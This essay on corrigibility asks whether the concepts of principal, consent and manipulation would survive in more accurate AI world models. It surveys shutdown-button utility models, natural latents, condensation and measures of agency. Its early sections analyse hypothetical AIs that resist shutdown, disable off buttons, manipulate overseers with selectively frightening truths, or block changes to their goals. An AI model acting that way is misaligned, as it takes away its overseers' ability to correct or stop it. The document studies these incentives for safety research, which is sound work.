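# Whether the concepts of principal, consent and manipulation persist across world models

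## What corrigibility asks an AI to understand

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order them. AI safety researchers took up the idea because they don't expect to give a powerful system exactly the right goals at the first attempt, so people must be able to correct it afterwards. The disposition depends on three human concepts: the principal (the person or body whose corrections have authority over the AI), consent (what that person has agreed to) and manipulation (illegitimate ways of influencing that person). Researchers disagree about whether any accurate model of the world would contain these concepts, as it would contain temperature, or whether they are human constructs that a more detailed model would drop.

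The standard case is a shutdown. An overseer decides to turn off an AI that expects to achieve more of its goal if it keeps running. The AI could disable the off button or talk the overseer out of pressing it. Engineers can describe a disabled button in terms of wires and code, but persuasion is harder to describe. Suppose the AI truthfully tells the overseer that the shutdown will also stop the pump that cools a laboratory freezer, and she waits until someone has moved the samples. She might also have waited if the AI had invented the freezer or played on her fear of losing her job. The AI would then have manipulated her rather than informed her, but the button would be in the same state.

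An AI that keeps running for an hour after a shutdown order is defying the overseer unless she consented to the delay, and consent obtained by lying doesn't count. The AI also has to know whose order it is dealing with. The order may come from a cleaner who leaned on the button, a thief who has the overseer's password, or a director who can overrule her. A rule that forbids cutting the wire and deceiving the overseer, but leaves the AI free to warn about the freezer, has to draw on the concepts of principal, consent and manipulation.

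### The definition, and what the mathematics leaves out

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the definition that later work still starts from. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they require at least the following:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
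2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

They then tried to secure a small part of this mathematically. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) rewards normal work if nobody presses, and gives a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. This can reward manipulation, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if nobody presses, and the chance of a press is 50%. A manipulative action is worth only 9, because it takes effort, but it cuts the chance of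 a press to 10%. The default action then has an expected score of 5 + 0.5*c* and the manipulative one 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the agent manipulates whenever *c* is below 7.75. If *c* is too high, the agent instead has an incentive to frighten the programmers into pressing.

The stand-in for manipulation here is "an action that costs something and makes a press less likely", which Soares and colleagues say is not a definition. An agent that reassures the programmers by taking extra trouble to make a new subsystem corrigible also fits this description. The description also leaves out a lot of manipulation.

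One repair is to compensate the agent so that it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. It then has no incentive to change the odds of a press, but it also acts as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose an agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 to it. Building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the agent considers only the cases where the button stays up, and in all of those the coin lands heads. The problem is worse when people control the button. If the agent foresees that its overseers will shut it down on hearing news it counts as good, it has an incentive to change the overseers. The formula has terms only for buttons and observations, so the people who press are just another part of the mechanism.

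Soares and colleagues argue that penalising deception leaves the incentive to deceive in place, so the agent looks for exotic ways to shift the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the penalised definition. They wanted a system that never runs that search. In the discussion of the forum post *Simplifying Corrigibility*, its author proposes narrowing corrigibility to shutdown alone and treating the ban on manipulation as part of "safe exploration", which means avoiding drastic and permanent side effects. This may well make the engineering more manageable, but the AI would still have to recognise manipulation in order to avoid it.

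Nayebi (2026) restates the shutdown requirements from the 2015 paper and describes corrigibility as a "universally neutral" safety target, since it does not require anyone to write down all of human value first. How neutral it is depends on the concepts it uses. If the concept of manipulation depends heavily on human values, specifying corrigibility would require writing down some of the values it was supposed to let us postpone.

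### World models and natural abstractions

A world model is whatever a mind or machine uses internally to predict what it will observe. When a girl comes home flushed and coughing, her father uses his world model to predict a bad night. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity in such a model that nobody observes directly but that explains the observations. The girl's infection, for example, is a latent that explains her flush, her cough and the thermometer reading. An ontology is the set of things and properties a world model uses to describe the world. Her great-grandmother's ontology of illness included fevers and chills, while a doctor's includes viruses and immune cells. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) describes the practical worry for AI as how to get a model's ontology to include particular things, such as paper clips or people.

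An ontological shift occurs when a system learns more and replaces its ontology with another, usually finer one. When medicine began to explain illness by viruses, it kept the concept of fever and explained it better. It dropped the idea of a chill that enters the body through wet hair, because nothing in the new account corresponds to it. An AI that learns far more about human beings than we know may go through a similar shift, and it could either keep the concept of manipulation with a better explanation or find that nothing corresponds to it.

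The main argument that these concepts persist across world models is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits it into three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away from the system. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the gearbox. For balls bouncing in a box, chaos wipes out every detail except the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

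Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical matters and hopes to prove much of convergence as theorems. That project later led to the exact conditions he and David Lorell call natural latents. Convergence matters for corrigibility because people care about trees, cars and other people, all of which are latents, and give orders in those terms. If convergence holds, an AI that learns the world well will have the latents those orders refer to.

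The hypothesis is much more plausible for trees than for justice. A mind can recover a human concept from the world to the extent that the concept depends on the thing it describes. The concept of a tree depends mostly on properties of trees, such as their height, trunks and hard wood, whereas the concept of justice depends not only on what people do to one another but also on human social instincts and cultural history, both of which could have been different. Any group of cooperating agents may arrive at some core of justice, perhaps a rule about cheating and repayment, but much of the detail around it would be specific to humans.

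A defender has two replies. The first is that natural concepts may be well separated, with no near-copies of "tree" that aren't "tree", so a rough indication is enough to pick out the right one. The second is that a concept with an accidental origin can become worth learning because powerful agents act on it. People sue, resign and stop trusting one another when consent is violated, so anyone who wants to predict people should model what they count as consent. The second reply seems to me stronger for the concepts at issue here, but it only gives an AI a reason to learn what consent is. Like an anthropologist studying a foreign taboo, the AI could understand consent in full detail and have no inclination to respect it.

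### Having a concept and acting on it

Arguments about natural abstractions often conflate three questions: whether the AI represents a concept, whether its version matches the human one, and whether the concept guides what the AI does.

An AI can have a concept that is reasonably called "manipulation" but is still the wrong version. Suppose its concept amounts to "telling the overseer something false". That fits nearly every example its designers thought of, but it misses the case where the AI keeps the overseer from pressing the shutdown button by telling her only true facts, chosen and timed to frighten her. The AI's concept matches the correct one in ordinary cases but differs in high-pressure cases like this one, where corrigibility has to work.

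An exact match between an AI's concepts and ours doesn't determine how the AI will behave either. A confidence trickster, for example, understands trust better than most of his victims do and uses that understanding to deceive them. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent clever enough to realise that its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has, by default, a reason to stop them from installing that goal, because the change scores badly by its current goal. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research outline, treats a good representation of human values in the world model and a system that "points" at this representation as separate steps, and describes the two together as far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

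*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that an AI can know what "honesty" means without caring about it. But it argues that such concepts are more likely to end up shaping what current AIs want because these AIs have to grasp them very early in their development. The claim is reasonable, but it is only about likelihood, so an AI's use of the word "honesty" doesn't show that honesty motivates it.

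### The two theses

On one view, principal, consent and manipulation are convergent latents, meaning variables that different world models would all tend to learn. Any system that deals with people has to predict whose instructions others will follow, which acts they will treat as permitted and when they will feel cheated, and a few simple variables let it predict all three across a very wide range of situations. A more detailed ontology would then explain these variables without discarding them, just as people kept the concept of water after chemistry explained what water is made of.

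The other view is that principal, consent and manipulation are human-specific constructs, useful to creatures with our instincts and our ignorance, and that a finer ontology would have no place for them. The agreement among today's AI systems is weak evidence against this view. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current systems are converging on the statistical signature of the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories, rather than on one objective inventory of reality. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has questioned the concept of manipulation in particular, arguing that a better causal model of people may leave no room for it. The answer need not be the same for all three concepts, and a concept might still apply in central cases but not in borderline ones.

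A similar dispute about corrigibility as a whole has gone on for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper, suspects that corrigibility has a simple core but doubts that a capable AI would settle into it. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online resources for his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls corrigibility "anti-natural" because intelligence works by finding ways around obstacles, including an overseer with a button. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same resources, adds that if correctable AI had a natural shape, it should have shown up in toy models, but workshops of mathematicians didn't find one.

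Paul Christiano expects the opposite. In an essay also titled *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that judging whether a proposed action would mislead someone is easy compared with devising the deception, so an AI able to manipulate its overseer should also be able to predict that she would object. He thinks a roughly corrigible AI would help make itself more corrigible, which gives designers a broad target. He puts the odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance at maybe 50–50.

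Christiano's argument about prediction and the "anti-natural" argument largely address different questions. The first concerns whether an AI will have a good enough concept of being misled, and the second concerns whether such a concept would keep governing a system that is very good at getting what it wants. They conflict where Yudkowsky has suggested that Christiano's sense of what is easy to predict is itself anthropocentric. Christiano replies that the task is objectively easy relative to the scheming it has to catch. He is probably right about plain lies, but this is less clear for selective truths that frighten an overseer, since people disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

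Commenters on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post that reprints the book's resources, also challenge the evidence from toy models. They object that these models assume an agent that ranks every outcome on a single scale and maximises its expected score, which animals, companies and language models don't do. The failure to find a natural shape for corrigibility might therefore be due to the framework. Soares and colleagues had already written in 2015 that a solution might mean giving up utility maximisation altogether, though they could not say what would replace it.

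## When a concept is guaranteed to carry over to another world model

Two world models can make exactly the same predictions and still contain different concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob are watching coin flips. Alice thinks the coin has a fixed bias. She starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and revises her estimate after each flip. Bob has no concept of bias. He pictures an urn that starts with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and thinks of each flip as drawing a ball at random and putting it back along with a new ball of the same kind. After 7 heads in 10 flips, both give the next flip an 8 in 12 chance of heads. They will also agree about every later flip, so they can't use experiments with the coin to find out whose concepts are right.

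*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) credits the philosopher W. V. O. Quine with popularising this problem. It means that an AI could in principle predict its overseer perfectly without having any concept of manipulation. In practice, concepts seem to converge a great deal. A small child learns a new word from a handful of examples, so she must have narrowed down the possible meanings before she heard it. But that observation is about human children, and a designer who wants an AI to keep a concept would like to know when it is certain to carry over.

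### Translating a goal into a new ontology

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt at the problem that starts from goals. It imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and is meant to keep a room at a certain temperature, a goal its programmers defined in terms of the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum mechanics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its world model. de Blanc rejects defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings instead. Those readings would carry over to any new ontology, but they are only a proxy for the room's temperature, and the agent might tamper with them.

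de Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. He works with simple models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a signal. The old ontology O₀ comes with a utility function U that scores its states. The procedure looks for a map φ that turns each state of the new ontology O₁ into a set of probabilities over the old states. A new state's score is then the average score of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

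To find φ, the procedure also builds a second map from old states to new ones and adjusts both maps until each model simulates the other as well as possible. It translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same in the other direction and for the signals. It measures the mismatches and adds them up using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

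de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matches the ends to the ends and splits the new middle cell about evenly between the two old inner cells. The right end gets a score of 1 and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope.

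The example works well partly because the agent can see the ends. If it had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give that cell a score of 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5. It's hard to say whether that is right. Translating the middle cell into the old ontology and back returns the same cell only 28% of the time.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same possible actions. For the question of which concepts persist, there is a further difficulty: the search always returns the best map it can find, however bad that is. A doctor who used it to translate the old idea of a chill that enters through wet hair would get back some mixture of viruses and immune cells, with no warning that the idea had nothing to correspond to.

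### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell look for a guarantee instead of a best fit. They ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is recoverable from Bob's world model, whatever concepts he uses.

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning they hold probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Each has a model with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. They may disagree about everything else, but they have to agree on how to divide some part of the world into at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, and on the probability of every combination of their values.

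The first condition, mediation, applies to both agents' latents. A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything that connects them, so that they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, early rolls of a loaded die help predict later ones, but only because they reveal how the die is loaded. Someone who already knows how it is loaded learns nothing about later rolls from the early ones.

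Redundancy is the condition that each observable on its own is enough to determine the latent. Any small patch of a photograph of a red bicycle shows the colour of the frame, so the colour is redundant across the patches. Real cases are rarely perfect, so Wentworth and Lorell allow an error ε and require

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ for someone who knows Xᵢ. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

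A natural latent satisfies both conditions, mediation and redundancy. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of X₁ and X₂ mediates between them, but it contains too much to be determined from either one alone. A constant can be determined from either observable, but it explains none of the dependence between them. A natural latent must contain everything the observables share, and each observable alone must be enough to determine it.

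### Why the guarantee holds

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant latent. Suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, so they are independent given Λ. Suppose also that Λ′ is a redundant latent that can be red or blue, so X₁ alone determines its colour, and so does X₂ alone. X₁ and X₂ must then always indicate the same colour. But if some value of Λ allowed both colours, independence would mean that, given that value, X₁ sometimes indicated red while X₂ indicated blue. This is a contradiction, so Λ alone must determine the colour.

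If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates by assumption, and a latent that mediates determines any redundant one, so Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's model.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that mediates, including X₁ itself, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. He may also use X₂, for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be recoverable in both cases, X₁ and X₂ must each determine it on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

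This converse depends on letting Bob choose very odd latents. Failing the test means only that Alice can't rely on this theorem. The concept may still appear in every mind that anyone actually builds, so failure isn't evidence that it is parochial. If both agents use natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names.

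Bob's urn shows how a concept can survive in a model that seems to lack it. If we split a long run of flips in half, the first half affects the second in Bob's model only through the number of balls of each kind in the urn at the halfway point, so that count mediates between them. The share of "heads" balls is also very nearly the coin's bias, so Alice could get a good estimate of the bias from Bob's urn, even though Bob has never heard of it.

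### The coin and the gas

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example of the central theorem. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is almost redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median.

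The exceptions are nearly fair coins. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful coins take up about 6% of the range. For those coins, one batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the other batch's median. Averaged over all coins, the uncertainty is about 0.06 bits, or 0.058 by exact calculation. The theorem's bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Anyone whose model includes the coin's bias can therefore tell, with very little uncertainty, which side Carol noted.

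The median is not a natural latent. Coins that land heads 60% and 95% of the time have the same median, so someone who knows only the median can still learn a lot about the second batch of flips from the first. The bias is a better candidate. Wentworth and Lorell argue this informally for a loaded die, where the first 500 rolls and the second 500 give about the same estimate of how it is loaded.

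Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas that has settled in a sealed container. Any region with enough molecules in it gives a precise reading of the temperature, which is redundancy. Chaos scrambles the molecular details, so two regions some distance apart have almost nothing in common except the temperature, which is mediation. A model that tracks every molecule must therefore contain the temperature if it accounts for how the regions are related. So the concept of temperature used by de Blanc's agent with the thermostat survives the move to quantum mechanics, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about those regions.

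Researchers would also like to find natural latents in data, but a proof in this area failed. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser, "stochastic" definition, under which each observable must reveal as much about the latent as all the observables do together, but need not determine its value. Suppose a bathroom mirror fogs up at the same temperature at which a bather stops having goose pimples. The mirror and the skin each show which side of that threshold the room is on, but neither shows the exact temperature. Stochastic latents are fairly easy to look for, because one can search for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but they give weaker guarantees. In the forum post that introduced *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell describe their earlier paper, which relied on stochastic latents, as mediocre.

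In August 2025 they posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a proof that a stochastic natural latent always implies a strict one of comparable accuracy, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his and Jeremy Gillen's attempts to rescue the result, and a new proof appeared in August 2026. The theorems in *Natural Latents* don't rest on this result, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a separate proof of the central one.

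### What the guarantee leaves out

Natural latents need not exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that each fully reveals, and are otherwise independent. If Carol's batches contain one flip each, the two flips are related, since they agree two times out of three. But neither flip determines the other, so there is no exact natural latent between them. Longer batches help because many weak signs can together be strong evidence. Whether that works for a social concept depends on how strong the signs are and how they are grouped. For example, a signature and a patient's later account might each leave it unclear whether she consented.

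The agents also have to agree on how to divide up the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's earlier work, describe two particles on a line that are either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If we describe the system by the two positions, the information about which side the particles are on is redundant, because either position reveals it. Physicists also describe such systems by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, which is also correct but removes the redundancy. The 2025 theorems don't resolve this, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob divide the world in the same way. A person might divide a conversation into what the AI told the overseer and what she then decided. It isn't obvious that a model of the overseer's brain and the AI's hardware would divide events in the same place.

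Alice and Bob must also make exactly the same predictions about the observables. The theorems tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy, but if the two agents' predictions are merely close, their natural latents can differ by much more than their predictions do. This is a problem for the case that matters most here, an AI that predicts people better than people do. Alice's best option is to choose observables that she already predicts as well as anyone could, such as batches of coin flips. It's much less clear that she could find such observables for an overseer's state of mind.

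Chan, Lang and Jenner raise another problem about what "recoverable" means. Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output contains all the information in the input. Bob's latent might determine Alice's in the same way, with no feasible way to translate between them. An engineer who wants to check whether an AI has the concept of manipulation needs a translation she can compute.

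They also complain that the results available in 2023 dealt with infinite limits, such as what remains predictable at an infinite distance. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing next to it but is lost in the noise at the distance of another galaxy, so a useful theory has to work at ordinary distances. Wentworth and Lorell's newer theorems apply to finite systems and include error bounds, which largely answers this objection.

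As the review complained, no theorem yet shows that minds will actually use natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the inputs, so a system with limited internal capacity should tend to use it. It is also the largest variable that can be recovered from each input, so a system that must cope with losing an input should tend to track it. Both expectations are reasonable for efficient minds, but Wentworth and Lorell haven't proved them.

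Finally, the guarantee covers what Bob's model contains, not what he cares about. For example, he could know the room's temperature to a hundredth of a degree without caring whether Alice is too cold.

### Observers with different senses and aims

The choice of observables raises a more general objection, that abstractions depend on who is looking and what they want. Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that minds converge on the same abstractions almost entirely because they were alike to begin with. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however long it watches the world.

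A mind's aims also affect which concepts it uses. Harwood imagines a game on a grid of 36 pixels, in which a program moves a cursor and flips pixels between black and white. One program scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and another for a white outer rim and a black middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will use "rim" and "middle". A program with unlimited memory could use none of these concepts and instead list what to do at every pixel. Harwood thinks that once the natural abstraction hypothesis is limited to minds with the same senses, surroundings, constraints and aims, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

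Wentworth replied in the comments that the hypothesis requires an environment that rewards general-purpose ability and a mind that attains it, not similar senses or aims. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. A mind with general-purpose ability could do without natural abstractions, but only with exorbitant resources, for instance to simulate everything at the quantum level. He accepts that the hypothesis would be refuted if capable minds with different aims failed to converge.

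The gas shows how the world limits an observer's options. Suppose an agent cares only about where one molecule will be in an hour. Chaos makes any realistic measurement of that molecule useless long before then, so even with this unusual goal, the agent has no better summary to use than the gas's volume, pressure and temperature. Sensors can still make a difference, because an observer can only summarise what it can detect. A similar dispute arises over whether something counts as an agent.

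Harwood's objection is strongest against the idea that convergence happens by default. People can understand the dance honeybees use to tell one another where the flowers are, but only because some people wanted to and spent years studying it. Wentworth's reply shows that a capable AI could learn a human concept when it needs to, but leaves open whether the AI will need to.

One commenter on Harwood's post suggested putting both programs on the same grid. Each would then have to learn the other's categories to predict its moves. An AI that works among people has the same reason to learn what they count as consent or deception, but that reason gets weaker as its success depends less on what they do.

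### Condensation

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat has developed a rival account of shared concepts called condensation. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose tags match any of their questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, the clerk carries that chapter twice whenever someone asks about both subjects. It's better to put the chapter in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. The notebooks represent latents, and under the theory, an arrangement scores better if it separates shared information from the rest. Ordinary compression would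 make the whole library as short as possible, but might turn it into one unreadable block that the clerk has to decode in full for every visitor.

A condensation is perfect if answering any set of questions never requires fetching more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that two approximately perfect condensations of the same material have approximately corresponding latents. For repeated flips of one coin, one notebook holds the coin's bias, which is needed for every question, and each flip has its own small notebook for the remaining details.

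A natural latent is a single variable that captures everything a set of observables share. Condensation also allows latents that matter to only some of the observables, which seems to fit human concepts better. For example, the overseer's beliefs about the AI affect most of what she does, while a promise she made on Tuesday may affect only what she does on Friday.

Demski points out that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible even approximately, that the theory leaves out how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every matching notebook is hard to justify except by its results. The guarantee also depends on the observer, because the theorem compares models that answer the same questions, so two minds that want to know different things about an overseer are not guaranteed to agree.

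Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, considers cases where the conditions hold only roughly. If the latents in two models bear on clearly different sets of observations, he expects them to match one to one. His example of a harder case is a picture of a tree, with one latent for the tree's overall shape and another for a single branch. These are difficult to separate because one can't infer the overall shape well without looking at the area around the branch. In such cases, the theory guarantees only that a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. He would like examples less artificial than the dice he uses to illustrate the idea.

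Manipulation and honest persuasion may overlap, like the tree and its branch, rather than being separate, like two dice. Another mind could then have all the information in the human concept of manipulation, but spread over several variables that each also track something else. An engineer could recover the concept by combining those variables, but she wouldn't find a single variable in the AI to label "manipulation".

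## Whether accurate world models keep the concept of an agent

The concepts of principal, consent and manipulation all require agents, meaning things that act on what they want and believe. A principal gives orders, a person gives consent, and a manipulator interferes with someone else's choice. A world model without the concept of an agent would therefore lack these three concepts too. The concept of an agent might survive in an accurate world model even though the laws of physics describe particles and fields without referring to wants. Temperature is also absent from those laws, and that concept survived the move to quantum mechanics.

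### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. A cook who expects a pot left on the stove to boil dry takes the physical stance, reasoning from the pot's contents and the heat under it. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven takes the design stance, assuming that the clock works as its makers intended. This person doesn't need to know whether the clock has a spring or a battery.

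An observer who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, given its needs. She then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. These predictions are often imprecise. In a typical chess position she won't be able to predict the exact move, but she may be able to narrow a long list of legal moves to half a dozen worth considering.

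Dennett applies the intentional stance to people, most mammals, chess computers and even clams, which he describes as keeping their shells shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed. He counts anything as a believer in the fullest sense if we can use the stance to predict much of its behaviour reliably. He therefore does not separate things that really have beliefs from things that we merely find it handy to describe that way.

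Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, even though it behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. Taking the intentional stance towards the lectern adds no predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit.

### What the Martians would miss

That answer leaves Dennett open to an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could calculate everything people will do from the motions of particles. They could work out the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, even though they would see only particles on Wall Street, not brokers and bids. If the lectern has no beliefs because physics predicts its behavior just as well without them, then relative to the Martians we have no beliefs either.

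Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They can predict every motion of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other motions, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see this has overlooked a pattern in the world.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a test for when a pattern is real. Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If a shorter description exists, such as "alternate ten black and ten white, with these few exceptions", the picture contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

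His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, a huge arrangement of cells can work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who knows the rule can predict the arrangement perfectly by calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, but one who realises that it is playing chess can usually predict its move by working out the best move for White.

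The pattern therefore exists, but the Martians would not necessarily miss it. If they can calculate what the broker's fingers will do, they can also calculate what would have happened if he had dialled with his thumb, and they would find the same effect on the market. They have no need to look, because a short description is of little use to someone who can calculate without effort.

The broker's order in Dennett's example is close to a natural latent under Wentworth and Lorell's conditions from the previous section. It satisfies redundancy because we can learn what he ordered from either the telephone call or the exchange's records. It satisfies mediation because, once we know the order, we learn almost nothing more about the later trades from the details of his voice. A Martian model that accounts for the connection between the call and the market must therefore contain the order, even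 if the Martians have no word for it. The example gives much weaker grounds for expecting the model to contain the broker's reasons. He may have expected the price to rise, or he may have been following a client's instructions, and the records might not show which.

In his second argument, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will happen after Mrs. Gardner answers her telephone and learns that her husband is bringing the boss home to dinner. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle of wine. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a crossing five miles away to avoid a collision. He cannot explain how the Earthling succeeded without these calculations.

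In Dennett's example, a Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling treats his rival as someone who believes things and wants to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to recognise people as agents but couldn't lack the concept of an agent, since beings who observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves as agents. This is convincing for Martians who argue and bet with one another, but less convincing for a machine that predicts the world without ever dealing with an equal. Such a machine might not need to see itself as a believer.

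### Putting a number on agency

Researchers have since tried to make the stance precise enough to calculate with. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. One set of hypotheses contains agents, each of which pursues some goal nearly optimally. The other contains devices, which turn inputs into outputs with no reference to a goal. Each set assigns the observed behaviour a probability, averaged over its members. If both start with a prior probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

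P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the average for the agents and M_d the average for the devices. If the agents give a mouse's path through a maze a probability of 0.02 and the devices give it 0.005, for instance, the mouse is an agent with probability 0.8.

The averages depend on how much weight each hypothesis gets. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes two ways to weight the goals. One gives every goal the same weight. The other gives a goal the weight 2^(−λl), where l is the length of its description and λ is a constant, so simpler goals count for more. The second option favors the agent hypotheses for a mouse that reaches the cheese from any starting point, because "get to the cheese" is a short description of a goal, while a device that listed the correct turn at every corner would need a long one. The agent hypotheses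 have no such advantage for a mouse that always turns left, because a device that follows that rule also has a short description.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal test instead. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. An overseer who wants to stop an AI meets this definition, because she would leave the shutdown button alone if she learned that it was connected to the coffee machine. A rock doesn't meet it, because it would roll down a hill in the same way whatever lay at the bottom.

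In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues build on Dennett by measuring how much better we can predict a system if we assume that it pursues a given goal. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their running example, a mouse stands at a fork with cheese on the left or the right, with equal probability, and can tell which side the cheese is on. The mouse gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it.

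The assumption that the mouse wants cheese doesn't say how good it is at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence and, for each, use the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so as to assume as little else as possible. For the mouse this gives

P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the mouse might as well toss a coin, and at very large β it nearly always goes to the cheese. The score uses the β that predicts the mouse best, and equals the average of

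log₂ P(the turn it takes) − log₂ ½

that is, the improvement over a random guess, measured in bits.

If the mouse picks the cheese side 90% of the time, the best β is about 1.1, which gives a predicted rate of 90%. Each turn towards the cheese adds log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and each turn away subtracts 2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. A mouse that always picks the cheese side scores 1 bit, and one that picks it half the time scores 0.

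A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure isn't accidental either, though they note that one could give the score a minus sign.

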